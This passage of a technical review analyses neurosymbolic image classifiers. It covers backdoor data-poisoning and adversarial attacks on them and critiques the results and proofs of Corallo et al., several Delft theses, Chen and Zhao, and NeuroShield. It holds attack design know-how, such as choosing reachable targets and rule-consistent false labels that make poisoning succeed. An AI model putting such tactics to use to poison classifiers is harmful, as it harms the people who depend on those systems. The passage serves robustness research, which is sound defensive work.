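On MNIST Even-Odd, without concept labels in training, the digit predictions were so unreliable that the concept set contained all 100 digit pairs for every input. Trimming cut it to 12.1 pairs on average, and 90% of the trimmed sets contained the true pair. The network's digit predictions contributed nothing to this reduction, which Bortolotti and colleagues present as an eightfold improvement. Because the original set already held every pair, the trimmed set lists all pairs that add up to one of the plausible sums. There were 1.55 such sums on average, with about eight pairs each. The trimmed set does show how little the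 classifier knows about the digits, which a single confident prediction would have hidden.

The method requires true concept labels for its calibration examples, even when training used none. Measuring concept ECE also requires them, so a developer who wants to check for shortcuts must label at least some concepts by hand.

None of these checks applies to a purely neural classifier, because it has no concepts to compare with those labels. A purely neural XOR classifier can't confuse 0 with 1 in its output, since it outputs only whether the digits differ. Its concept ECE is undefined rather than good. It may rely on features that will fail on new data, and a tester would have to change the inputs and watch the predicted labels to find out. Richards and colleagues could see the problem in the neurosymbolic Pathfinder classifier by plotting the facts, but its accuracy and ECE would not have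 given them a reason to look.

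## Backdoor attacks on four reasoning tasks

The attacks covered so far change the inputs of a trained classifier. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead adds a trigger to some of the training images and gives those images false labels. If the attack works, the classifier behaves normally on ordinary images but gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. A symbolic program might prevent this because false training data can't change its rules.

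*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, by Marco Antonio Corallo and colleagues, tests this idea on four tasks. The neurosymbolic and purely neural classifiers differ only in how they get from features to label, and the neurosymbolic ones use a DeepProbLog program for that step. The program helps a great deal against some attacks and not at all against others, and a short calculation predicts most of the difference.

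### The tasks and the attacker

In the two arithmetic tasks, each input is a picture of one handwritten digit and a second number from 0 to 9, which the classifier receives as a symbol. Corallo and colleagues call this second number the context. The label is the sum or the product of the two numbers.

In the clothing task, the classifier has to identify the item in a picture, given a context that names another item. The program allows only items that suit the same season as the context item and go on a different part of the body. The driving task has no context. The network reads 21 yes-or-no concepts from a traffic scene, and the program uses them to derive a combination of four actions: forward, stop, left and right.

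The attacker supplies training data and can alter the image and label of 10% of the examples, but cannot change the context, the program or the training procedure. The attacks use four types of trigger: a small fixed patch, a slight warping of the whole image, a faint change to its frequencies, and an overlaid reflection. Each experiment ran with five random seeds.

A targeted attack gives every poisoned image the same label, the target. Its success rate is

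backdoor success rate = (inputs that the trigger turns into the target) / (all inputs considered)

where the inputs considered are those that the classifier gets right without the trigger and whose correct label is not already the target. An untargeted attack changes each label to the next one in order, and it succeeds if the trigger causes any wrong answer.

### Results by target

The table gives the success rates for the patch, warping and reflection triggers, in that order. The frequency trigger failed on both arithmetic tasks.

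| Task | Target | Purely neural | Neurosymbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 0.999 / 0.871 / 0.882 | 0.079 / 0.010 / 0.046 |
| Addition | 9 | 0.998 / 0.863 / 0.885 | 0.098 / 0.099 / 0.099 |
| Addition | 13 | 0.999 / 0.840 / 0.894 | 0.101 / 0.082 / 0.094 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 0.999 / 0.950 / 0.927 | 0.999 / 0.963 / 0.913 |
| Multiplication | 1 | 0.801 / 0.927 / 0.894 | 0.082 / 0.011 / 0.047 |
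| Multiplication | 13 | 0.599 / 0.890 / 0.894 | 0.000 / 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Multiplication | 24 | 0.807 / 0.803 / 0.896 | 0.100 / 0.067 / 0.088 |
| Multiplication | 81 | 0.801 / 0.916 / 0.934 | 0.073 / 0.010 / 0.036 |
| Clothing | Bag | 0.999 / 0.997 / 0.989 | 0.816 / 0.806 / 0.802 |
| Clothing | Trousers | 0.999 / 0.974 / 0.988 | 0.815 / 0.805 / 0.802 |
| Clothing | Ankle boot | 0.999 / 0.977 / 0.981 | 0.567 / 0.559 / 0.553 |
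| Clothing | T-shirt | 0.994 / 0.980 / 0.985 | 0.588 / 0.578 / 0.578 |
| Driving | Forward | 0.979 / 0.512 / 0.913 | 0.973 / 0.585 / 0.913 |
| Driving | Stop | 0.979 / 0.523 / 0.936 | 0.984 / 0.475 / 0.931 |
| Driving | No action | 0.996 / 0.532 / 0.943 | 0.993 / 0.465 / 0.943 |
| Driving | Forward and stop | 0.997 / 0.422 / 0.939 | 0.000 / 0.000 / 0.000 |

On the addition task, the attacks succeed at least 84% of the time against the purely neural classifier and at most 10.1% of the time against the neurosymbolic one. Results on multiplication are similar except for target 0, where the patch succeeds almost every time against both classifiers. On the clothing task, the neurosymbolic classifier's program reduces the success rate to between 55% and 82%. On the driving task, the program blocks only attacks that target the contradictory command to go forward and stop at the same time. Attacks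 that target the three coherent commands succeed about equally often against both classifiers.

These attacks would be hard to notice from ordinary test results. With these three triggers, clean accuracy stayed at 97% to 99% in arithmetic, about 92% in the clothing task and 81% to 85% in driving.

Some averages hide large differences between seeds. The patch trigger's rate for product 13 is 0.599 against the purely neural classifier, with a standard deviation of 0.489. Five runs would give almost exactly these numbers if the attack worked fully in three and failed in two. Similarly, a rate of 0.801 with a deviation of 0.395 fits four successes and one failure. The paper's text gives at least 0.84 for every attack on product 13, which contradicts the 0.599 in its table.

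The results for the frequency trigger are harder to interpret. Corallo and colleagues argue that it fails because of something about the arithmetic tasks, since the same settings worked on ordinary digit recognition. But its success rate on digit recognition was only 0.604, with a deviation of 0.403, so it was unreliable even on that simpler task. In the clothing task, it often reduced the classifiers' accuracy on clean inputs, in one case to an average of 62%. It worked much like the other triggers only in the driving task.

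### Reachability

A trigger can change what the network sees in the picture, but it can't change the context or the rule. Corallo and colleagues therefore ask how often a single false concept could produce the target. They call the answer the target's reachability:

R(target) = max_z Σ_c π(c) · 1[program(z, c) = target]

Here z is the concept that the trigger makes the network output, c is a context, and π(c) is the share of test inputs with that context. The last term is 1 if the program derives the target from z and c, and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the maximum over z because the attacker gets the best z.

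Multiplication shows the full range, if every context from 0 to 9 is equally common:

- For target 0, the attacker makes the network report a 0. Zero times any context is 0, so the reachability is 1.
- For target 13, no two digits have this product, so the reachability is 0.
- For target 24, the possible pairs are 3×8, 4×6, 6×4 and 8×3. Whichever of these digits the network reports, only one context in ten completes the product, so the reachability is 0.1.

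The patch trigger's success rates were 0.999, 0.000 and 0.100. Each false digit reaches a given sum in only one particular context, so every sum has a reachability of about 0.1.

The clothing results are also close to their limits. Bags and trousers suit every season, and no other item goes on the same part of the body, so they are compatible with every context item except themselves. Their reachability in the test data is 0.81, and the patch reached 0.82 for both. Splitting the results by context shows the rule's effect. When the target was a T-shirt, the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time if the context was trousers, sandals, sneakers or a bag, and never with any other context.

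Computing reachability takes no training, so a developer can use it to find weak targets before an attack happens, but it requires realistic context frequencies. Corallo and colleagues give a simpler version for an attacker who doesn't know the frequencies and assumes all contexts are equally common. That version gives 0.4 for the T-shirt, since four of the ten items are compatible with it. But those four items make up 59% of the test contexts, and the patch trigger succeeded 58.8% of the time, so a developer who relied on the simpler version would underestimate the danger.

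### An operand the attacker cannot alter

Most of the protection in arithmetic comes from the second operand, which the program receives as a trusted symbol. In the usual version of digit addition, both operands are pictures. If an attacker could put triggers on both, the network could learn to classify them as a 6 and a 7, and the sum would always be 13. The reachability of 13 would rise from 0.1 to 1, even though the rule of addition would be the same.

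The same is true of any task in which every concept comes from pictures that the attacker controls. Reachability is then 1 for every label that the program can derive and 0 for the rest. Driving is such a task, so the program blocks only the contradictory command. This protection is fairly weak, because an attacker who wants a car to drive through a red light would choose "forward" as the target anyway.

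Corallo and colleagues used one picture to avoid deciding which image should carry the trigger. They acknowledge that attacks on several images remain untested, and they suggest adding trusted context to other tasks as a defence. The arithmetic results support that suggestion, but they don't show that addition with two pictures would resist the same attacker.

Adding a filter to the unchanged purely neural classifier to reject any label that is impossible in the given context might provide part of the benefit. This would completely block product 13 and the contradictory driving command, and it would work as well as the program in the clothing task, where the concept and the label are the same. The program does more when the attack targets a sum of 13. That sum is possible with any context from 4 to 9, so the filter would let up to 60% of attacks through. The program limits them to 10% because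 the network reads the picture without seeing the context and can't output a different false digit for each context. The study did not include such a filter, so its results can't separate the effect of rejecting impossible labels from the program's additional effect.

### What the trigger teaches the network

The program does not recognise poisoned examples during training. It treats a false label like any other and rewards the network for whatever concept would explain it. Take a poisoned picture with context 8 and the label 24. Only a 3 gives this product, so the classifier's probability for the label is

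P(24 | x, c = 8) = p(3 | x)

and training pushes the network to read the marked picture as a 3. With context 6 the same trigger comes to mean 4, with context 4 it means 6, and with context 3 it means 8. With any other context, no digit explains the label. Its probability is then 0 whatever the network reports, and the example can't teach the network which digit to prefer.

The breakdown for target 24 fits this account. The attack succeeded in 14.4% of cases with context 8, 36.7% with context 6, 33.1% with context 4 and 13.7% with context 3. These are also the rates at which the network classified a marked picture as 3, 4, 6 and 8, respectively. They add up to 98%, so the network had learned to respond to the trigger with one of the four digits that can produce 24 almost every time. However, each of those digits produces 24 in only one of the ten contexts.

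Corallo and colleagues also plotted the features that the backbone computes. In the neurosymbolic classifier, marked pictures formed a separate group when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, a smaller share than in the purely neural one. The plots alone are not strong evidence of learning, because a visible mark might separate the pictures even in a classifier trained on clean data, and the plots include no such classifier. But tests with smaller amounts of poisoned data are consistent with the plots. With 2% poisoned data, the success rate for sum 13 had risen to 0.084 in the neurosymbolic classifier, close to its limit of about 0.1. In the purely neural classifier, it was still 0.059, the same as with less poisoned data, but it jumped to 0.972 at 5%.

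The paper concludes from this that the protection comes entirely from the program and that the backbone is no more resilient. This is a little too strong, because the program can apparently also keep the network from learning a faint trigger by making most false labels uninformative. Of the poisoned examples for sum 0, the network can learn only from those with context 0, which make up about 1% of the training data. The warping trigger's success rate there was 0.010, the same as for an attack with no effect, compared with 0.871 against the purely neural classifier on the same poisoned data.

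### Two problems with the success rates

An attack with no effect should score 0, because the formula excludes inputs whose correct label is already the target. Yet the failed frequency trigger scored 0.19 for product 0, 0.10 for sum 9, 0.06 for sum 13, 0.04 for product 24 and 0.01 for product 1. These are the shares of all digit pairs that have those sums and products. The breakdown by context for product 0 also includes 1,033 inputs with context 0, whose correct product is already 0. The published rates therefore seem to count the inputs that the formula excludes.

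This matters most for sum 9. For each context, exactly one digit gives a sum of 9. If the network reads marked pictures as digit z with probability p(z), the average rate over ten equally common contexts is

(1/10) · Σ_c p(9 − c) = 1/10

whatever the probabilities are. A rate of 0.10 is therefore guaranteed, whether the trigger works perfectly or does nothing. The figures for sum 9 show that the attacker can't get far with this target, but they don't show whether the network learned the trigger.

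The other problem is that the classifier can give wrong answers even when the attack's success rate is low. In the breakdown for sum 0, the attack succeeded in 96.6% of cases with context 0, so the network classified almost every marked picture as a 0. With context 5, it would answer 5 whatever digit the picture showed. The attacker fails to get a 0, but the user still gets a wrong sum about nine times out of ten. Corallo and colleagues do not report accuracy on marked inputs for the targeted attacks, though this would be at least as useful as the success rate to a user who needs correct answers.

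### Attacks without a fixed target

In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts as a success, and most of the program's advantage disappears. The table shows the purely neural rate first and the neurosymbolic rate second.

| Task | Patch | Warping | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.984 / 0.926 | 0.556 / 0.864 | 0.820 / 0.832 |
| Multiplication | 0.798 / 0.516 | 0.833 / 0.006 | 0.912 / 0.127 |
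| Clothing | 0.997 / 0.783 | 0.983 / 0.738 | 0.976 / 0.763 |
| Driving | 0.946 / 0.957 | 0.441 / 0.429 | 0.832 / 0.815 |

On the addition task, the attack changes each sum to the next higher one. The network can fit these false labels without breaking the rule of addition by reading every marked digit as one higher than it is. This works in every context for every digit except 9. The classifier's errors follow this pattern, with predictions shifted by one.

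With the warping trigger, the attack succeeds more often against the neurosymbolic classifier than against the purely neural one, at rates of 0.864 and 0.556. The purely neural rate has a standard deviation of 0.242, so the attack worked much better in some runs than in others. When Corallo and colleagues doubled the strength of the warping in a separate test, the rates were nearly equal, at 0.881 and 0.858. The neurosymbolic classifier thus seems to learn a weak trigger more readily. That would be a drawback of its ability to learn from few examples, since a network that only has to recognise ten digits can easily learn to read a triggered digit as one higher.

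Multiplication is the exception, with a neurosymbolic rate as low as 0.006. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible labels, but a more specific reason may be that most of the false labels contradict the multiplication rule. If the digit is z and the context is c, the false label is zc + 1. Another digit can produce that label only if zc + 1 is a multiple of c, which requires c to be 1. With 3 and 4, for example, the false label is 13, and no digit times 4 is 13. In about nine-tenths of cases c is not 1, so the network learns little from those false labels. An attacker who chose labels that fit multiplication would probably succeed much more often.

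*The Effect of Adverserial Attacks on Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Langeveld, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, provides some evidence for this. Langeveld attacked DeepProbLog on sums of two pictured digits. The trigger appeared on one picture, and the false label was the sum that would result if that digit were a 0, so every false label agreed with the rule. With tuned settings, the attack succeeded 100% of the time while clean accuracy stayed at 92%. The thesis relies on only a few training runs, but it shows that an attack's success depends heavily on the attacker's goal. An unaltered second picture prevents an attacker from forcing the sum 13 every time, but not from making one digit count as 0.

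Langeveld also tested whether a backdoor noticeably changes a theoretical upper bound on the risk of reasoning shortcuts. The thesis concludes that backdoors generally raise the bound. For addition, however, the bound was 5.609 for the best clean classifier and 5.607 for the best poisoned one, so checking it would not have revealed this attack.

### More robust on average

Corallo and colleagues conclude that neurosymbolic classifiers are more robust than purely neural ones "on average". This is true of the attacks they ran, but the average depends on which targets they chose. Over the five products and the three triggers that worked, the attacks' mean success rate is 0.23 against the neurosymbolic classifier and 0.87 against the purely neural one. Four of the five products have a reachability of 0.1 or less. For product 0 alone, both rates are 0.96.

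An attacker would choose the target with the highest success rate, so that rate is more informative than the average across targets. With the patch trigger, the neurosymbolic classifier's highest rate among the tested targets is 10% in addition, 100% in multiplication, 82% in the clothing task and 99% in driving. For the purely neural classifier, it is at least 99.7% in every task. By this measure, the program gives strong protection in addition, some in the clothing task, and practically none in the other two.

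The averages in the paper's comparison with reachability include the failed frequency trigger, which lowers the figure for product 0 from 0.96 to 0.77 and makes the classifier look safer than it is. For the driving target "forward", the comparison lists 0.684, although the four detailed results average 0.846.

### Rules that act only during training

DeepProbLog uses its logic program in every prediction, so it never outputs a label that the program can't derive. Other methods use rules only in the training loss, which penalizes outputs that break them. Four more bachelor's theses from Delft, all from June 2025, attacked classifiers trained this way. Each covers few runs, but together they show how the weaker link between rules and output changes the result of an attack.

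Two of them study Logic Tensor Networks, a method that turns a logical statement into a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and trains the network to raise it. For digit addition, the statement is that every pair of pictures has two digits that match the pictures and add up to the given sum.

Guranda (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks*, put patches of different sizes and positions on the pictures and changed the sums as if each marked digit were a 1. With one marked picture, the success rate ranged from 12% to 100%, and clean accuracy was at least 90%. With both pictures marked, the success rate was 0% in all four tests, but Guranda counted a success only if the network read each marked picture as a 1. The false label was always 2, which the network can also reach by reading the pictures as a 0 and a 2. In one of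 these tests, the classifier gave the attacker's sum of 2 in 45% of cases.

On sums of two-digit numbers, four of the nine attacks had a success rate of 100% according to the thesis, but they also reduced accuracy to 0.3%, and a classifier that inaccurate would be unlikely to be used. Three other attacks are more worrying because they succeeded 97% of the time while accuracy stayed at 90% or higher. All of these results come from a single random seed.

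Chiru (2025), in *How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, examined a less conspicuous attack that alters the pictures but leaves their labels correct. It succeeded at most about 15% of the time. When the attacker also changed the labels, success rose to about 75% on a task of finding the remainder when one digit is divided by another, but it hardly changed on addition. The stronger attack's effect on clean accuracy is unclear, since the abstract reports no effect and the conclusion reports a 12% reduction.

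The other two theses use semantic loss, which adds a penalty for breaking logical rules to the ordinary training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · rule penalty

The weight λ sets how much the rules count during training. After training, the network alone produces the labels, so in this report's terms it is a purely neural classifier that learned with the help of rules.

Becerra Merodio (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, trained such classifiers to recognise 40 attributes of faces. The attack was meant to make them label every marked face as having a mustache. It succeeded 98.8% of the time without rules and 68.1% of the time with 50 rules. These included the rules that a person with a mustache is male and does not have the attribute "no beard". When the rules about mustaches were removed, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. Rules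 helped only if they mentioned the attacker's target, which a defender would have to guess in advance.

The 68.1% attack success rate may also understate the method's vulnerability. When Becerra Merodio varied the size and position of the trigger, the rate moved between 68% and 78% and was still fluctuating at the end of training. Raising λ from 0.2 to 2 cut attack success to 9.4%, but it also lowered balanced accuracy from about 77% to 63%, where guessing would score 50%.

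In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats*, Hamar (2025) chose an imaginary flying animal with hooves and flippers as the attack's target. If the rules worked as they do in DeepProbLog, the classifier could never produce such a combination. The attack still reached a high success rate against two sets of rules extracted automatically from the data. A third set of about 300 rules, which Hamar had partly checked by hand, reduced that rate considerably, but poisoning a larger share of the training data overcame those rules too.

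## Attribute models built to resist attack, and proofs of robustness

In digit addition and the CIFAR-10 table, one false concept can change the label. A designer could guard against this by choosing concepts so that any two classes differ in many of them, which would let the correct concepts outweigh a false one. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) develop this idea and try to prove that it works.

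### A learned second stage

A neural probabilistic circuit first uses a neural network to read attributes from a picture. An attribute is a concept with a fixed list of values, such as colour or shape. For a no-entry sign, the attributes are red, circle and slash. The second stage is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that stores how often attributes and classes occur together. It can quickly compute the probability of a class y given any combination of attributes a. The score for a class is

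P(y | x) = Σ_a P(y | a) · Π_k P(a_k | x)

where x is the picture and a_k is the value of attribute k. This is the formula for a symbolic program with one change: a learned probability P(y | a) replaces the program's 0 or 1. Nobody writes the rules, so the model is not a neurosymbolic classifier in the strict sense. But a written program is the special case in which every P(y | a) is 0 or 1, so the mathematics applies to both.

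The two stages train separately. Unlike the neurosymbolic digit classifiers of Richards and colleagues, the network learns from attribute labels on every training image, which makes reasoning shortcuts much less likely.

### Does the reasoning layer come free?

Suppose an attacker changes the picture x to x̃ within some budget. Chen and Zhao measure the effect by total variation distance, which is half the sum of all the changes in probability:

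d(P, Q) = ½ Σ_i |P(i) − Q(i)|

It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves elsewhere. Their theorem takes the worst picture within the budget for each input, averages over inputs, and shows that

d(labels) ≤ d(attribute combinations) ≤ Σ_k d(attribute k)

The proof of the first inequality starts from the change in one label's probability:

P(y | x) − P(y | x̃) = Σ_a P(y | a) · [P(a | x) − P(a | x̃)]

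Replacing each bracket with its absolute value cannot make the total smaller. Summing over all labels then removes the circuit, because the values of P(y | a) for any one attribute combination sum to 1. This leaves the distance between the old and new distributions over attribute combinations. The second inequality assumes that the network predicts the attributes independently. One can then switch the attributes from their old probabilities to their new ones one at a time, and each switch moves the combined distribution no further than that attribute's own distribution moved.

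Chen and Zhao conclude that the model's robustness depends only on the network and that adding the circuit does not reduce it. Many concept models put a linear layer on top of the concepts, and this layer can multiply a small change by a large weight. The theorem shows that a circuit cannot amplify a change in this way. Neither can the rule of addition, since the proof works for any fixed P(y | a).

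However, an upper bound doesn't imply that the second stage makes no difference. The theorem holds both for a circuit that assigns every combination to the same class, which never changes its answer, and for one that gives each combination its own class, which passes on the whole change.

The bound also concerns probabilities, and a small change in those can still change the label. Suppose a network reads five digits and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.8 and the next digit up 0.2. The correct sum then has a probability of only 0.8⁵ = 0.33, while the sum that is one too high has 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.41. A program that adds up the probabilities of all readings therefore gets the sum wrong, although one that received only the most probable digits would get it right.

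Finally, the theorem contains no comparison with a purely neural classifier, which does not need to recognise the attributes and might be harder or easier to attack.

### Accepting a few wrong attributes

If an attacker makes the network read the no-entry sign as blue, the most probable combination becomes blue, circle, slash. No sign looks like this, so the circuit has little basis for choosing a class. Yet the combination is only one attribute away from the right one. The robust variant uses this fact. It keeps the same trained network and circuit, and changes only how they combine:

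1. List the attribute combinations that are common enough in the data, and assign each to its most probable class.
2. Count the attributes in which two listed combinations differ. The smallest count between combinations of different classes is d_min.
3. Calculate the number of wrong attributes to accept, r = ⌊(d_min − 1)/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Give each class a neighbourhood, made up of its listed combinations and every unlisted one that differs from any of them in at most r attributes.
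5. Add up the network's probabilities over each neighbourhood, and let the whole neighbourhood count as if it were one of the class's listed combinations.

With V_c for the listed combinations of class c and N_c for its neighbourhood, the score is

score(y) = Σ_c P(a ∈ N_c | x) · Σ_{a ∈ V_c} P(y | a)

and the scores are then scaled to add up to 1.

Error-correcting codes use the same formula for r. If every two classes differ in at least three attributes, a combination with one mistake differs from its own class in one attribute and from any other class in at least two. When the minimum difference is four, r is still 1, because two mistakes could produce a combination equally far from two classes.

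MNIST-Add3, one of the test collections, shows the effect. It contains the combination 6, 3, 7 but no other combination that differs from it in only one or two digits. Suppose the network gives each correct digit a probability of 0.98, and an attack cuts this to 0.02 for the first digit. The probability of the exact combination falls from 0.94 to 0.02, while the probability of its neighbourhood, which requires at least two of the three digits to be correct, falls only from 0.999 to 0.96.

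The method treats a new combination of digits as a mistake, a weakness that tests on this collection cannot reveal. A genuine picture of 9, 3, 7 lies in the neighbourhood of 6, 3, 7, so the robust variant would output 16, whereas a written rule for addition would give the correct sum, 19.

Under the formula, the CIFAR-10 table has no protection. Cat and dog differ only in retractable claws, so d_min = 1 and r = ⌊0/2⌋ = 0, and the robust variant could not tolerate even one wrong concept. Seven yes-or-no concepts would in principle be enough to tolerate one error, because the Hamming code, a classic error-correcting code, has 16 combinations of seven values, any two of which differ in at least three. But those combinations are chosen arithmetically, and the visible features of animals and vehicles are unlikely to match them.

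Ordinary digit addition also has r = 0, because changing one digit always changes the sum. The full German traffic sign collection, GTSRB, has r = 0 too. Chen and Zhao suggest adding new attributes or repeating existing ones. Repeating an attribute increases the nominal distance, but a change to the picture that causes an error in one copy will probably cause errors in the others.

### Does the robust variant have a better guarantee?

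Chen and Zhao also offer a theorem to show that the robust variant withstands attacks better. It assumes a randomised network in which no change within the budget can multiply or divide an attribute value's probability by more than e^ε. With K attributes, the probability of a combination of values can change by a factor of at most e^(Kε). With α = e^(Kε) − 1, they prove that the robust variant's bound is at most α and the ordinary circuit's is at most α times half the number of combinations. For five digits, the second limit is 50,000 times the first.

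But the same assumption gives a much tighter limit for the ordinary circuit:

½ Σ_a |P(a | x̃) − P(a | x)| ≤ ½ Σ_a α · P(a | x) = α/2

This is half the limit for the robust variant. The paper's example of a case that reaches both of the original limits also fails, because it subtracts probability from combinations that had zero probability. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer the robust variant, and the case for it depends on the experiments.

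### Tests on four selected collections

To get a useful r, Chen and Zhao limited which attribute combinations could occur. They compared the two circuit models with two other concept models, one with a linear second stage and one, called DCR, that learns logical rules. All four learned from attribute labels. There was no purely neural classifier. Clean accuracy, in per cent, was almost perfect:

| Collection | Attributes | d_min | r | Linear | DCR | Ordinary circuit | Robust circuit |
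|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 99.02 | 98.54 | 99.32 | 99.37 |
| MNIST-Add5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 99.37 | 99.21 | 99.40 | 99.51 |
| CelebA-Syn | 8 | 4 | 1 | 99.83 | 99.45 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| GTSRB-Sub | 4 | 3 | 1 | 99.42 | 99.42 | 99.57 | 99.49 |

The digit tasks are much easier than they look because a classifier can solve them without adding. MNIST-Add3 uses ten of the 1,000 possible combinations, and MNIST-Add5 uses ten of 100,000. In both, no digit appears twice in the same position, so any one image is enough to identify the combination and its sum. CelebA-Syn consists of generated faces with ten combinations of features such as hair colour and glasses. GTSRB-Sub merges traffic signs into four broad classes and leaves out the no-entry sign.

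The attacker knew the network's weights but aimed only at the attributes. In the main tests, the attack tried to change one attribute to any wrong value, and Chen and Zhao averaged the results over the attributes. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), with a limit on either the largest pixel change or the overall size of the change (the 2-norm), and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also uses the 2-norm.

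| Collection | PGD, largest pixel change | PGD, 2-norm | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 | Robust circuit far ahead of ordinary | Robust circuit far ahead of ordinary | Both near 100% |
| MNIST-Add5 | Robust above 80%, ordinary below 40% at 0.11 | Robust above 80%, ordinary below 60% at 11 | Robust near 100%, ordinary declines |
| CelebA-Syn | Both high and almost equal | Both high and almost equal | Both near 100% |
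| GTSRB-Sub | Almost equal | Not tested | Not tested |

The two circuit models share a network and differ only in how they combine the stages. On MNIST-Add5, that difference more than doubled accuracy under attack, so robustness does not depend on the network alone. Both circuits did better than the linear model and DCR on the first three collections, though those two models trained their own networks. The Carlini–Wagner results are weaker evidence because that attack ran for only ten steps.

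The robust circuit's lead was largest when no more than r digits were attacked. It was up to 45 points ahead of the best other model with one attacked digit on MNIST-Add3, and 37 points ahead with two on MNIST-Add5. Attacks on more digits reduced the lead.

On GTSRB-Sub, a single attack often caused errors in several attributes. For example, diamond-shaped signs in this collection are always white, so a network may use the shape to recognise the colour. The formula for r counts wrong attributes, but it offers little protection if attributes tend to go wrong together. Training on attacked images reduced this problem and made both circuits more robust.

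None of these attacks targeted the final label. To defeat the robust circuit on MNIST-Add3, an attacker would want two digits to match the same wrong combination, such as the 9 and 6 in the combination 9, 6, 8. An attack that accepts any wrong digit will often fail to produce such a match. An attack on the whole model could therefore be considerably stronger, but the published figures don't show by how much.

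Any measure of stability has to be reported with accuracy, because a useless classifier can still be stable. In another test, Chen and Zhao set r to 5 on MNIST-Add5. Every combination then fell into every neighbourhood, so the picture no longer affected the answer. The attack success rate was 0, and accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack. Always answering 26 would be right about 30% of the time, because three of the ten combinations add up to 26.

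### NeuroShield and the full set of traffic signs

*NeuroShield* (Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) keeps all 43 classes of GTSRB and uses rules only during training. A ResNet18 backbone feeds an ordinary classification head and several extra heads that predict attributes such as shape, colour and icon. The rules list each sign's expected attributes. A stop sign, for example, should be red and octagonal.

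The main rule loss compares the confidence in the class with the confidence in its attributes. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

loss = −log min(Π_j p_j^(w_j) / p_class, 1)

Here p_class is the probability of the predicted class, p_j is the probability that attribute j has the value expected for that class, and w_j is a weight that increases for attributes the network often gets wrong. Suppose p_class is 0.9, the three attribute probabilities are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, and all weights are 1. The product of the attribute probabilities is 0.43, its ratio to p_class is 0.48, and the loss is 0.74. If p_class drops to 0.4, the loss is 0. The network can therefore avoid the penalty by recognising the attributes better or by being less confident in the class.

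A second loss encourages the network to spread its probability evenly over signs with the same listed attributes. The usual cross-entropy loss still trains it to choose the exact sign. After training, the ordinary head alone gives the label, so NeuroShield is a purely neural classifier, like the networks trained with semantic loss in the backdoor studies.

The attack budget was 8/255, about the same as in the PNNL digit tests. FGSM is a single-step attack and usually weaker than PGD. Below, "mixed" training means training on both clean and attacked images, as in NeuroShield's two adversarial versions.

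| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.67% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Rules only | 97.90% | 38.30% | 19.90% |
| FGSM only | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| FGSM, mixed | 96.40% | 46.70% | 34.10% |
| FGSM, mixed, with rules | 98.20% | 63.10% | 42.68% |
| PGD only | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.65% |
| PGD, mixed | 7.00% | 44.3% | 39.70% |
| PGD, mixed, with rules | 98.5% | 65.75% | 56.00% |

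Rules alone lowered the network's accuracy against PGD from 25.5% to 19.9%. Adversarial training alone raised it to between 34% and 40%, and combining the two raised it to 56%. Sarvestani and colleagues credit the rules with 17.35 points, the difference between 56.00% and the 38.65% for training on PGD images only.

That baseline is hard to trust because it classifies 4.5% of clean images correctly but 38.65% of attacked ones. An attacker may always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a properly working attack can't exceed clean accuracy. The baseline with mixed training has the same problem (7% and 39.7%), even though it trained on clean images too. Sarvestani and colleagues suggest that strong attacks distorted what the network learned about clean images. A fault in training or testing seems at least as likely, because their version with rules trained on the same two kinds of images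 and kept 98.5% accuracy on clean ones.

The FGSM comparison is more believable because its baseline works. With mixed training, the rules raised accuracy from 46.7% to 63.1% under FGSM, and from 34.1% to 42.7% under PGD. This suggests a real gain of about nine points against PGD, the stronger attack, although the results don't include the spread between runs. The experiment also lacks a version with attribute heads but no rule losses, so some of the gain could come from learning to predict attributes, which may itself improve the backbone.

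A version trained with a much larger FGSM budget, 0.5, reached 74% under FGSM but only 25% under PGD. A network can therefore learn to resist a one-step attack but remain vulnerable to one with more steps.

### From intervals to a proof

Formal verification tries to prove that no change to the input within the budget can alter a classifier's answer. A failed attack doesn't prove this, since a better attack might succeed. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of proof from neural networks to systems that also contain a symbolic program.

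The method begins with an interval for every pixel. If a pixel has the value 0.5 and the budget is 0.001, its interval runs from 0.499 to 0.501. Each layer of the network turns the intervals it receives into new ones. For example, if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The last layer gives an interval for the probability of each digit.

The intervals then pass through the program. Compiled rules contain only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so an existing verification tool can treat them as more layers of the network. If a 3 and a 5 each have a probability of at least 0.9, the reading 3+5 adds at least 0.81 to the probability that the sum is 8. The tool certifies an input if the lowest possible probability of the correct sum is higher than the highest possible probability of every other sum.

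This method never certifies an input that can be attacked, but it can fail to certify a safe one because it does not account for two intervals depending on the same quantity. For example, p + (1 − p) is always 1, but if p lies between 0.7 and 0.9, interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so an uncertified input may be open to attack, or it may be safe but have bounds too loose to prove it.

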